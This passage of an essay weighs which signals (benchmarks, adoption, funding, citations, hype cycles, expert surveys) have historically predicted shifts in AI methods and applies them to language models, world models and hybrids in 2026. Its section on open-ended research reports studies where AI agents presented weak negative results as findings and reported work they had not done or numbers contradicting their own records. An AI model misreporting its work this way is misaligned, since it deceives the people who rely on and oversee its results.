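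Herman also looked for users. By early November 2007, a W3C group had collected 16 case studies of deployed systems and nine of prototypes, from 11 countries. Most combined data within a single organisation or field. Herman also reported that volunteers had published over 2 billion triples as linked data, and he expected real-world applications of this data "soon". The evidence for this error is therefore moderate. Advocates knew the difference between a standard and its use, but seem to have assumed that use would follow. Stuart Schechter of Microsoft Research saw the lack of demand more clearly in the Pew and Elon survey: "It's been a decade and everyone still says 'semantic what?'"

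Finally, most forecasters did not extrapolate the progress of rival methods. By 2007 statistical systems had led in speech recognition for well over a decade and had won major translation tests. Gartner's claims, as Herman quotes them, omit learning from text, and Cardoso asked about ontology editors, languages and reasoners. Dede and Grudin considered AI, but they judged it by its history of broken promises and overlooked the areas where its measured performance was improving.

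There is fairly strong evidence that forecasters neglected these trends, though the published answers are only a selection. There is weaker evidence that extrapolating the trends would have produced an accurate forecast. No benchmark measured whether agents could book appointments, and Pereira's warning that nobody could schedule research advances applied to learning as much as to ontologies. A careful forecaster in 2010 could have judged learned methods more likely than hand-written descriptions to eventually produce such agents, but had little basis for saying when.

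## Whether the same signals called other changes of method in AI

Now that learning from text has won, it is easy to say that a forecaster in 2007 should have extrapolated benchmark trends. If a historian checks 20 worthless signals, each equally likely to have pointed to the winner or the loser, about ten will have pointed to the winner. A historian who writes up only those ten will seem to have discovered how to forecast. Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more likely than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who had been told a result rated it more probable than other readers did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

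It is fairer to try the same signals on other cases, under rules set in advance.

1. Use only data that the public could see at the time.
2. Fix a date for a reason unrelated to what the signals showed, and ignore everything later.
3. Name the rival. Nobody can check a forecast that neural networks will win until someone says what they will beat.

The benchmark signal favours the approach that led the most relevant shared test on the chosen date. The adoption signal favours the one that more people used outside research, and the funding signal favours the one that attracted more money. A signal that favours neither approach gives no prediction.

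Even with four cases, a perfect record could easily be luck. A signal no better than a coin flip has a 1 in 16 chance of being right all four times, so among 20 such signals there is a 72% chance that at least one will be.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers designed for reasoning. Their programs would consist of logical rules, and hundreds of processors would draw inferences in parallel. The project, which spent more than $400 million, competed with ordinary general-purpose computers. The end of 1987, roughly halfway through, is a natural date for the test.

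Funding favoured Japan's project, but it was weak evidence that Japan had chosen the right method. The United States and Britain had started large programmes of their own, and American companies had set up the Austin consortium where Lenat began Cyc. These efforts were largely responses to Japan's announcement.

Benchmarks gave no indication of the outcome, because no shared test showed whether the project's machines did anything useful better than an ordinary computer. The project measured their speed in logical inferences per second, and the last ones exceeded 100 million, the low end of the original target.

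Low adoption was a warning sign. Some companies sold expensive computers specialised for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI, until customers found that ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) reproduces a list of AI's setbacks that includes the collapse of the Lisp machine market in 1987 and the "quiet disappearance" of the original goals of Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1990s. The Japanese project's machines also had to compete with ordinary workstations. In 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, but few took it.

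### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks became fashionable in the late 1980s, after researchers popularised a way to train networks with several layers. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes how other statistical methods gradually overtook neural networks in the 1990s by promising better results from more tractable mathematics. One of the main rivals was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. In image recognition it usually worked on features people had designed, such as the directions of edges.

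At the end of 2007, five years before the outcome was clear, all three signals pointed to support vector machines, which later lost to neural networks. Support vector machines led PASCAL, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, and were more widely used, while neural networks attracted little money. Neural networks did hold the record for reading handwritten digits, and banks used them to read cheques, but these were narrow tasks.

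The change came in October 2012 with the results of the ImageNet contest, in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto entered a deep (many-layered) neural network. Its published error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for its nearest rivals. An anonymous vision researcher, who remembered the figures as 17% and about 27%, described the reaction to Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) in *La revanche des neurones*. The researcher said that when someone in the audience asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, whether these were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he replied that they were exactly the same.

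Few people had expected this. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said that anyone who had predicted in 2011 that deep learning would soon be front-page news would have seemed to be "smoking something really strong" (Hao 2019, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*). But in August 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network had cut the word error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, so a forecaster who followed speech as well as vision had about a year's notice.

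### Neural translation, 2014 to 2016

Phrase-based translation had led research for about a decade by September 2014, when groups at Google and the University of Montreal described neural networks that translated whole sentences. The end of 2014 is a reasonable date for the test.

On a standard English-to-French test, Google's neural system scored 34.8 BLEU, below the best phrase-based result of 37.0. By the end of October, Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues had reached 37.5 by handling rare words better. Half a point on one pair of languages is a small lead, but the new method had gained almost three points in two months. The large public translation services still used phrase-based systems, so adoption was evidence against a change. Funding was not a clear signal, because Google's purchases of Hinton's start-up in 2013 and the AI company DeepMind in 2014 were investments in neural networks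 generally, not specifically in translation.

The benchmark correctly signaled the change to neural translation. In the 2016 round of the annual translation contest, human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural systems best or joint best in seven of the eight directions they entered, among systems limited to the shared training data. That autumn Google began moving its public service to a neural system. In a human comparison on simple sentences, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the old one.

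### The predicted end of deep learning

In January 2019 Hao published a count of the words in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers posted up to November 2018 in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a public collection of research papers. "Logic", "constraint" and "rule" had declined most among the common words, and "data", "network" and "performance" had grown most. Neural networks had risen steeply since the early 2010s. Hao nevertheless reported that the era of deep learning might soon end.

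The count didn't support that forecast, mainly because mentions of neural networks were still rising. The collection also began only in 1993 and held a fraction of the field's work, as Hao acknowledged. The forecast came from Domingos's observation that a different technique had led in every decade.

| Period | Leading technique, according to Hao | Broader grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks | Learning from data |
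| 1970s | Symbolic approaches | Hand-written rules |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems | Hand-written rules |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks | Learning from data |
| 2000s | Support vector machines | Learning from data |
| 2010s | Neural networks | Learning from data |

The middle column changes at all five opportunities. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another change as

(changes + 1) / (opportunities + 2) = 6/7, or about 86%

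The right-hand column changes only twice, which gives 3/7, or about 43%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how finely the forecaster divides the techniques, and six periods are too few for a reliable estimate either way.

The usual signals were a better guide. In January 2019 neural networks led the main tests in vision, speech and translation, ran in widely used products and attracted most of the new money. The leading systems of late 2026 are still deep neural networks. The 2020s are not over, but the prediction that their lead would end "soon" was wrong. When asked what would come next, Domingos said, "I want to patent the answer," and Hao's article named no rival.

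### The four cases together

| Case and date | Rivals | Winner | Benchmarks | Adoption | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, end of 1987 | Logic machines, general-purpose computers | General-purpose computers | No call | Right | Wrong |
| Image recognition, end of 2007 | Neural networks, support vector machines | Neural networks | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Translation, end of 2014 | Neural, phrase-based | Neural | Right, narrowly | Wrong | No call |
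| Deep learning, January 2019 | Deep learning, any successor | Deep learning, so far | Right | Right | Right |

Adoption pointed to the established method in all four cases, but a newcomer replaced that method in two of them, so adoption could not help a forecaster tell when a replacement was coming. Only benchmarks pointed to a newcomer that went on to win. Funding was the worst signal, because funders backed one expensive failure and missed the most important success.

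The choice of date matters a lot for image recognition. At the end of 2011, support vector machines still did best on object recognition tests, but the speech result would have given a forecaster good reason to doubt them.

### Counting citations and topics

Cardon and colleagues tracked changes of method in AI by comparing how often later work cited research on neural networks ("connectionist" research) and symbolic research, which represents knowledge in rules and logic. Symbolic research dominated from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. That looks like a warning more than 15 years before the ImageNet result.

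The citation curve was probably not such a signal. The search terms in the English version, *Neurons spike back*, include neither support vector machines nor Bayesian methods, so the comparison omits the main rivals of neural networks in the 2000s. If a year's citations were 20 to symbolic work, 40 to neural networks and 100 to support vector machines, neural networks would have twice as many as symbolic work but less than half as many as support vector machines. Hao did count these methods, and found steady competition among them through the 1990s and 2000s. Cardon and colleagues also gathered their publications in 2018, so their curve seems to include citations that older papers received only after deep learning had succeeded, which nobody could have seen in 1995.

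*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) covers about 12,500 papers on language processing. A program grouped words that often occurred in the same papers into topics, then estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. If a year has three papers, and probability makes up 60%, 30% and 0% of their text, the topic's share for that year is the average, 30%.

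Work on probabilistic models began to grow in 1988, while work on meaning declined sharply from 1978 to 2001. Of the ten papers from 1988 that best fitted the new statistical topics, six were about speech or came from authors who had already published on speech recognition. Nine appeared at conferences, but only one at the field's main conference. Statistical methods therefore entered language research largely from speech research, where shared tests had already shown that they worked, and mostly through less prestigious conferences.

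Topic counts can mislead too. The count for speech recognition rose abruptly in 1989 and fell after 1994. The rise partly reflected a DARPA workshop held in exactly those years, whose papers are in the collection. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) tracked authors as they changed topics and found a more lasting effect. Government-sponsored evaluations between 1989 and 1994 brought new people into the field, and authors who had worked on older subjects took part in them before moving to probabilistic methods. Most of the speech researchers left when the evaluations ended.

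Anderson and colleagues presented their study in July 2012, three months before the ImageNet result. Their data ended in 2008, and neural networks shared a single topic with human cognition, in a cluster labelled "Discourse". A forecaster who looked for the next dominant method among the largest topics would not have found neural networks.

### Whether hype cycles predict anything

Gartner's hype cycle is a chart on which new technologies rise to a peak of inflated expectations, fall into a trough of disillusionment and then climb towards ordinary use. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presented it as a scorecard for separating hype from reality and a guide to when companies should adopt a technology. Gartner says this often takes three to five years, though some technologies "fall off along the way".

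Most seem to. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten do not recover. A forecaster who trusted the chart and gave every technology in the trough a 90% chance of recovery would have an average Brier score of

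0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49

which is about twice as bad as always saying 50%. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found that Gartner's own technology databases did not match the model consistently.

These tests also have weaknesses. Gartner positions technologies on its charts by judging the mood around them, and drops them without saying whether they succeeded or failed. Generative AI was on a 2024 chart and gone from the next, according to BigDATAwire, though it had not failed. Mullany's article, republished by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), notes that the first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition as nearly mature, decades too early. Mullany also found that major technologies could go unnoticed even as they became mainstream, according to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020).

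The Economist's base rate was more useful than the cycle, but a base rate for technologies in general cannot replace evidence about a particular one. When only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods or services, the article suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future. This was a false alarm, as use of AI has grown enormously since then.

### Computation, hardware and pendulums

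There are three well-known attempts to explain why AI's methods change. In "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay of March 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He said hand-written knowledge helps at first and satisfies the people who write it, but progress then stalls, while search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

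The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in "A Better Lesson", that people were still supplying knowledge. People had designed the successful vision networks with a structure that helped them recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture, so the networks did not need to learn that structure from data. The correction is fair, but much of Sutton's argument still holds, because one such design works for thousands of categories, far more than a hand-written rule does.

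Sutton's lesson is harder to apply as a forecasting rule than it looks. The Fifth Generation relied on search and massive parallel computation, which the rule favours, but people would have had to write its knowledge by hand, which counts against it. Someone in 1982 could therefore have used the rule to argue for either side. The rule also gives no dates. Neural networks needed about 25 years to benefit from cheaper computation, so a research student who followed the rule in 1990 would have waited a long time for results.

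In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered an explanation for such delays. Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks mostly perform large numbers of similar multiplications, which ordinary processors of the 1990s did slowly. Graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to do them very fast.

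The ImageNet story supports this. The researcher Cardon and colleagues interviewed thought the winning network would never have worked if Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky had not got several graphics processors to work together. Church and Liberman quote LeCun's remark that when hardware is too slow and software hard to obtain, "people will find ways to dismiss good ideas". Money can have a similar effect. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that from 1964 to 1974 the symbolic groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money from ARPA, as DARPA was then called, and the US Air Force. These groups also had access to scarce large computers, so other methods had less chance to show what they could do.

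Hooker's argument is difficult to test, because nobody can observe how a neglected method would have performed on hardware that nobody built. Suitable hardware is also not enough to make a method succeed, as the Fifth Generation's machines showed. But those machines had few other buyers, while gamers paid for the development of graphics processors, just as Canada paid for the translations that IBM used. A forecaster could have watched for methods that benefited from something others were already paying for. In 2009, three years before the ImageNet result, researchers at Stanford reported that graphics processors trained some deep networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

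Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* proposed that language research had swung about every 20 years between empiricism, which learns from data, and rationalism, which starts from rules and logic. Empiricism led in the 1950s and 1990s and rationalism in the 1970s, so Church suggested, with a question mark, that the 2010s might bring a return to rationalism. Church admitted that the article's oscillating curve was "drawn to make a point" and did not come from data. A reviewer pointed out that the pattern implied a rationalist peak in the 1930s, although both camps were prominent then.

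Church's better argument was that statistical researchers had prospered by picking the easy problems, which depended on nearby words. In "The therapists at the clinic on Main Street accept Plan P", a model that uses only the two previous words predicts "accept" from "Main Street" and cannot use "therapists". Church expected the next generation to face these longer connections once the easy problems ran out. His diagnosis was right, but neural networks solved much of the problem by learning from still more text.

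Church and Liberman conceded in 2021 that the expected rebellion had come but had revived neural networks instead of rules. Church (2014) had made a safer prediction in *The Case for Empiricism (With and Without Statistics)*, that tomorrow's dominant trend would probably not be "what's hot today". This proved correct for translation within two years. But Church named no successor and set no deadline, so he could have made the same prediction just as easily in 2019, when it would have been wrong for at least the next seven years.

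### How much notice the useful signals gave

Shared tests gave about two years' notice of the change in translation and one year's notice in image recognition, if the forecaster also watched speech recognition. They gave much longer notice of the rise of statistical language processing, which speech results had pointed to since the late 1980s. They also produced false alarms, such as when commercial translation systems beat IBM in 1993 and 1994. A test was most informative when a new method overtook an established one and kept improving with more data.

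Success in a neighbouring field is another promising signal. Statistical methods spread from speech to text, and neural networks from speech and vision to translation. However, this pattern comes only from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it has not yet been tested as the other signals were. The signal can also come far too early. Neural networks were reading bank cheques in the 1990s, but a forecaster who expected them to recognise ordinary photographs soon afterwards would have waited well over a decade.

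None of the three signals pointed to neural networks at the end of 2007. A careful forecaster would have backed support vector machines for the next five years and been wrong, but could have limited the penalty by avoiding overconfidence. Giving support vector machines an 80% chance would have resulted in a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.98 for a 99% chance (lower is better).

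## What the signals say about AI approaches in 2026

A forecaster in December 2026 is in much the same position as one at the end of 2007. One approach leads, its critics expect it to stall, and nobody knows the outcome. Under the rules from the earlier cases, the forecaster must name the rival approaches before looking at any signals.

### Three approaches and their backers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a language model on text and then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If an agent tries to book an appointment on a practice website ten times and succeeds three times, training makes the steps it took in those three attempts more likely. The companies favour this approach because a model can practise any task that a program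 or another model can grade, so it no longer learns only from text that people have written.

A world model predicts how a situation changes, usually after learning from video. Given a state and an action, it estimates

P(next state | current state, action)

An agent can try out several actions in a world model before it takes one. A language model explains why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase by relying on what people have written about such objects, whereas a world model could predict what happens when somebody pushes the trophy in.

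LeCun, a neural network pioneer, left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. He thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). His design predicts an abstract summary of the next state instead of every pixel, because most pixels, such as those of leaves moving in the wind, are unpredictable and don't matter. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, co-founded another world-model company, World Labs.

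The remaining approach combines learned models with symbolic parts such as logic, rules or programs. Marcus, Lassila and Hendler favour it because the symbolic part can check what the learned part proposes. Graph retrieval and Lean proofs are working examples. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program derived what followed from them.

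These approaches overlap, which makes forecasts about them hard to score. For example, when a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it, supporters of language models and supporters of hybrids can both claim the success. Anyone who predicts that world models will replace language models by 2030 should say in advance whether the prediction would count as correct if OpenAI trained a language model to predict video.

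### Paid work and falling prices

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can do freelance work that somebody paid for. It covers 240 projects, including animation, architectural drawing and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the original professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

| When | Highest score | Agent |
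|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Best at launch |
| Early 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort |

The two middle scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In 13 months, the best agent's acceptable projects rose from about 6 to about 99. The odds of success rose 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70, and another 27-fold rise would bring the score to about 95% by December 2027.

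That extrapolation is fragile. Part of the improvement came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use files and tools. The Center for AI Safety strengthened it for its mid-2026 tests. Only one model made the latest jump, and the others in Anthropic's table scored between 18% and 21%. Even so, a rise this large on tasks that clients paid for is much better evidence than anything the Semantic Web's supporters had in 2006.

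Prices have also fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline slows from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% two years later.

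One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investor subsidies explain part of the fall. That is a fair point about the industry, but Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of its revenue. A loss that size can't account for a 13-fold fall.

Another reader pointed out that open-ended work also needs retries and a person to approve the result. For such work, the price of a benchmark score is a poor guide to the price of a finished job. If an agent's run costs $5 and the time a person spends checking it costs $50, making the run 13 times cheaper lowers the total from $55 to $50.38, or by about 8%.

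### Few tests include the rivals

None of these results compares language models with world models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that the language model Claude Opus 5 easily led ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently an agent learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. World models ought to do well on such a test, and at robotics too, but Anthropic's table lists only language models' scores on the robotics test RoboDojo Sim. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, and the next best model scored 39.4%.

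These results weaken the claim that language models can't handle new environments or physical tasks, but they don't show that world models would do worse. Language models lead on the tests their makers report, while world-model companies mostly demonstrate their systems in other ways. DARPA avoided this problem in speech recognition by making every team transcribe the same recordings. A forecaster would learn more from a similar contest, in which robots from all three camps tidied the same unfamiliar kitchens, than from another ten-point gain on a mathematics test.

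### Tasks that nobody can grade automatically

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, such as choosing a research question or recognising that an idea has failed. All three helped run the study they cite as evidence, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

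The study gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, web access, and computers for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agent usually added caveats instead of changing the research. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes.

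The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a tiny sample, and both models have since been superseded. But other groups have reached similar results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions the scientists had set. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

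Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains. This complicates the argument, because the agents had a clear target that a program could measure and still lacked a good enough idea. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports similarly mixed internal results from OpenAI, whose agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. Tests can usually check code, so the lack of a grader is unlikely to fully explain these failures.

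Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply even though people judge its projects, perhaps because each client supplied a clear brief. There is good evidence for a gap between well-defined and open-ended work, but much less evidence that the gap is growing. Showing that would take at least two measurements of open-ended research, made the same way at different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

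### Users who pay

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A person who asks one question a week counts towards that total, but Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled.

Revenue is stronger evidence than free use, because free users may stay only while the service is free. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, but at the slower rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

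In 2006 and 2007, Hendler and Herman pointed mostly to finished standards and tools. Anthropic, by contrast, has customers who pay because they expect something useful. These customers also don't have to wait for others to adopt the technology, as Lucy's clinic did, because a programmer can benefit from a coding agent even if nobody else has one.

Revenue can still be a misleading signal. Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that pay for its models partly with investors' money, so a fall in investment could reduce sales before ordinary demand changed. High revenue in 2026 shows that language models are useful now, but as in the four earlier cases, adoption is a poor guide to whether another approach will replace them.

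### What investors are betting on

| Company | Approach | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Language models | About $895 billion in future spending commitments |
| Cognition | Coding agents built on language models | Over $3 billion raised in its latest round |
| AMI | World models | $1.03 billion raised |
| Emulate | World models | In talks in September 2026 to raise up to $700 million |
| World Labs | World models | Agreed in September 2026 to join the chip maker AMD |
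| Harmonic | Language models that write Lean proofs | $120 million raised in November 2025 |

Fortune's article gives Anthropic's commitments, and *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the coding company's third funding round of the year. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) gives AMI's total. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Emulate, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). World Labs (2026) announced that it expected its deal with AMD to close by the end of the year but did not give a price.

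Anthropic's $895 billion is mostly a promise to buy computing and infrastructure over many years, so it is not comparable with the other sums. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The sums raised by start-ups are easier to compare. Cognition's latest round was about three times AMI's total and valued the company at more than 50 times its yearly revenue rate, so investors were paying mainly for future growth.

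Anthropic's losses are weak evidence about its approach to AI. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that lenders can exchange for shares.

Spending on this scale pays for more experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A world-model company with $1 billion can't run as many large experiments, so its method could look worse than it is, as Hooker argued about hardware. But the rivals still have substantial funding. AMI alone has raised more than ten times DAML's budget for 2001 to 2005, before adjusting for inflation,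 and World Labs will soon have a chip maker's backing.

Financial commitments can't show which method will lead in five years. Much of the computing Anthropic has ordered could also train world models, so its commitments are partly a bet on computing in general. A company can also fail while its technology succeeds. If slower growth left Anthropic unable to meet its commitments, that would be strong evidence of bad planning but only weak evidence against language models.

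### What experts expect

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The survey, run by the association's panel on the future of AI research, had 475 respondents, most of them academics. About six in ten of those who answered a question on reasoning thought symbolic techniques should make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

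The result is hard to score because the meaning of "current approaches" can change. In early 2025, long training by reinforcement learning was fairly new. If AGI arrives through a language model trained mostly that way, optimists and sceptics could both say they were right. The Pew and Elon survey had the same weakness because one question covered both a method and its effects.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an outcome instead, in a survey held in April and May and reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

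The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. Multiplying these gives roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or a 40% chance by 2050. By the same method, the chance by 2039 is about 20%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047. The survey closed before AI systems made their biggest advances in mathematics, so its answers may already be out of date.

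Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his forecast because of those advances. Earlier in 2026 he thought AI that surpasses people was probably at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

Patel's argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Language models prove theorems by trying many combinations of known ideas and checking each one. He thinks the same persistence works in AI research, because laboratories care less about new theory than about whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that current systems show very little ability to ask powerful questions. He answers that they have solved a Millennium Prize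 problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, without that ability.

That answer works for problems somebody has already stated. Owen and Bye's test closely resembled the kind of AI research Patel describes, with a measurable target and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the agents fell far short. Patel would probably expect newer models to do much better, so repeating the test would be a good way to check his argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he also accepts one of the sceptics' main complaints, that models' weak ability to learn limits their productivity at work.

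A well-informed person's change of mind is worth noticing, but it can reverse. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's Brier score will be 0.64 if this happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while Kokotajlo's will be below 0.25 if it happens and above 0.25 if it doesn't. Both forecasts will be easier to judge than Gartner's from 2007 because they include a date and a probability.

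### How earlier benchmark forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021: best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| August 2021: best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| August 2021: accuracy on small images altered to fool the system, by June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| 2022: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
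| 2025: AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% chance | Happened in September 2026 |
| April–May 2026: longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 forecasts from experienced forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the rest, including the Millennium forecast, which appears in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The last row uses a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The test measures tasks by how long they take human experts.

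Forecasters underestimated progress on almost every question here. On the Olympiad, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and experts 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The Millennium forecast scored better, at 0.16, but its timing was poor. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years implies about 6% a year, and the event came within about a year of the forecast.

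Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. They were too optimistic about the altered images, and nearly all the other questions involved mathematics, exams or code, where answers are easy to check. The table justifies raising cautious forecasts somewhat for tasks of that kind, but it gives much less reason to raise them for running a research project or changing how hospitals work.

### Where the comparison with the Semantic Web holds

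The evidence on AI in 2026 has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence on the Semantic Web in 2006. Prominent advocates and large investors still influence one another. The Semantic Web's reasoners did well on LUBM's clean, artificial data, and language models do best on tasks with a reliable grader. In both cases, success on easier tasks is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the systems handle messier work.

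The comparison fails on the most important points. Five years after the *Scientific American* article, nobody had an agent that could do what Lucy's agent did in it. In 2026, agents operate ordinary websites, people pay for them, and public tests show where they succeed and fail.

World models resemble the Semantic Web more closely, since they have famous supporters, plenty of money and few results on shared tests. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 strengthened the theory behind his design but found that current models are still brittle. But neural networks looked just as unpromising in 2007, and LeCun was among those who persisted with them. A method that failed and one that later won both showed these signals, so they are a poor reason to dismiss world models.

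Language models are now in the position that support vector machines held in 2007 and phrase-based translation in 2014. A newcomer replaced the established method in two of the four earlier cases, and Laplace's rule turns that into

(2 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 50%

This estimate is almost certainly too high for the next five years. Two of the cases were included because they were famous changes of method, and neither losing method was improving as fast as language models are.

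### What would count against language models

A forecaster can decide now which results should lower confidence in the leading approach. The thresholds below are judgements, but setting them in advance makes bad results harder to explain away.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | How much it should count |
|---|---|
| A world model or hybrid beats the best language models on a test that all of them entered, and widens its lead in the next round | A great deal |
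| The best score on the Remote Labor Index is still below 60% | Quite a lot, since the current trend leads to about 95% |
| Expert reviewers still reject nearly every paper in repeated tests of open-ended research | Quite a lot against Patel's forecast, less against ordinary commercial use |
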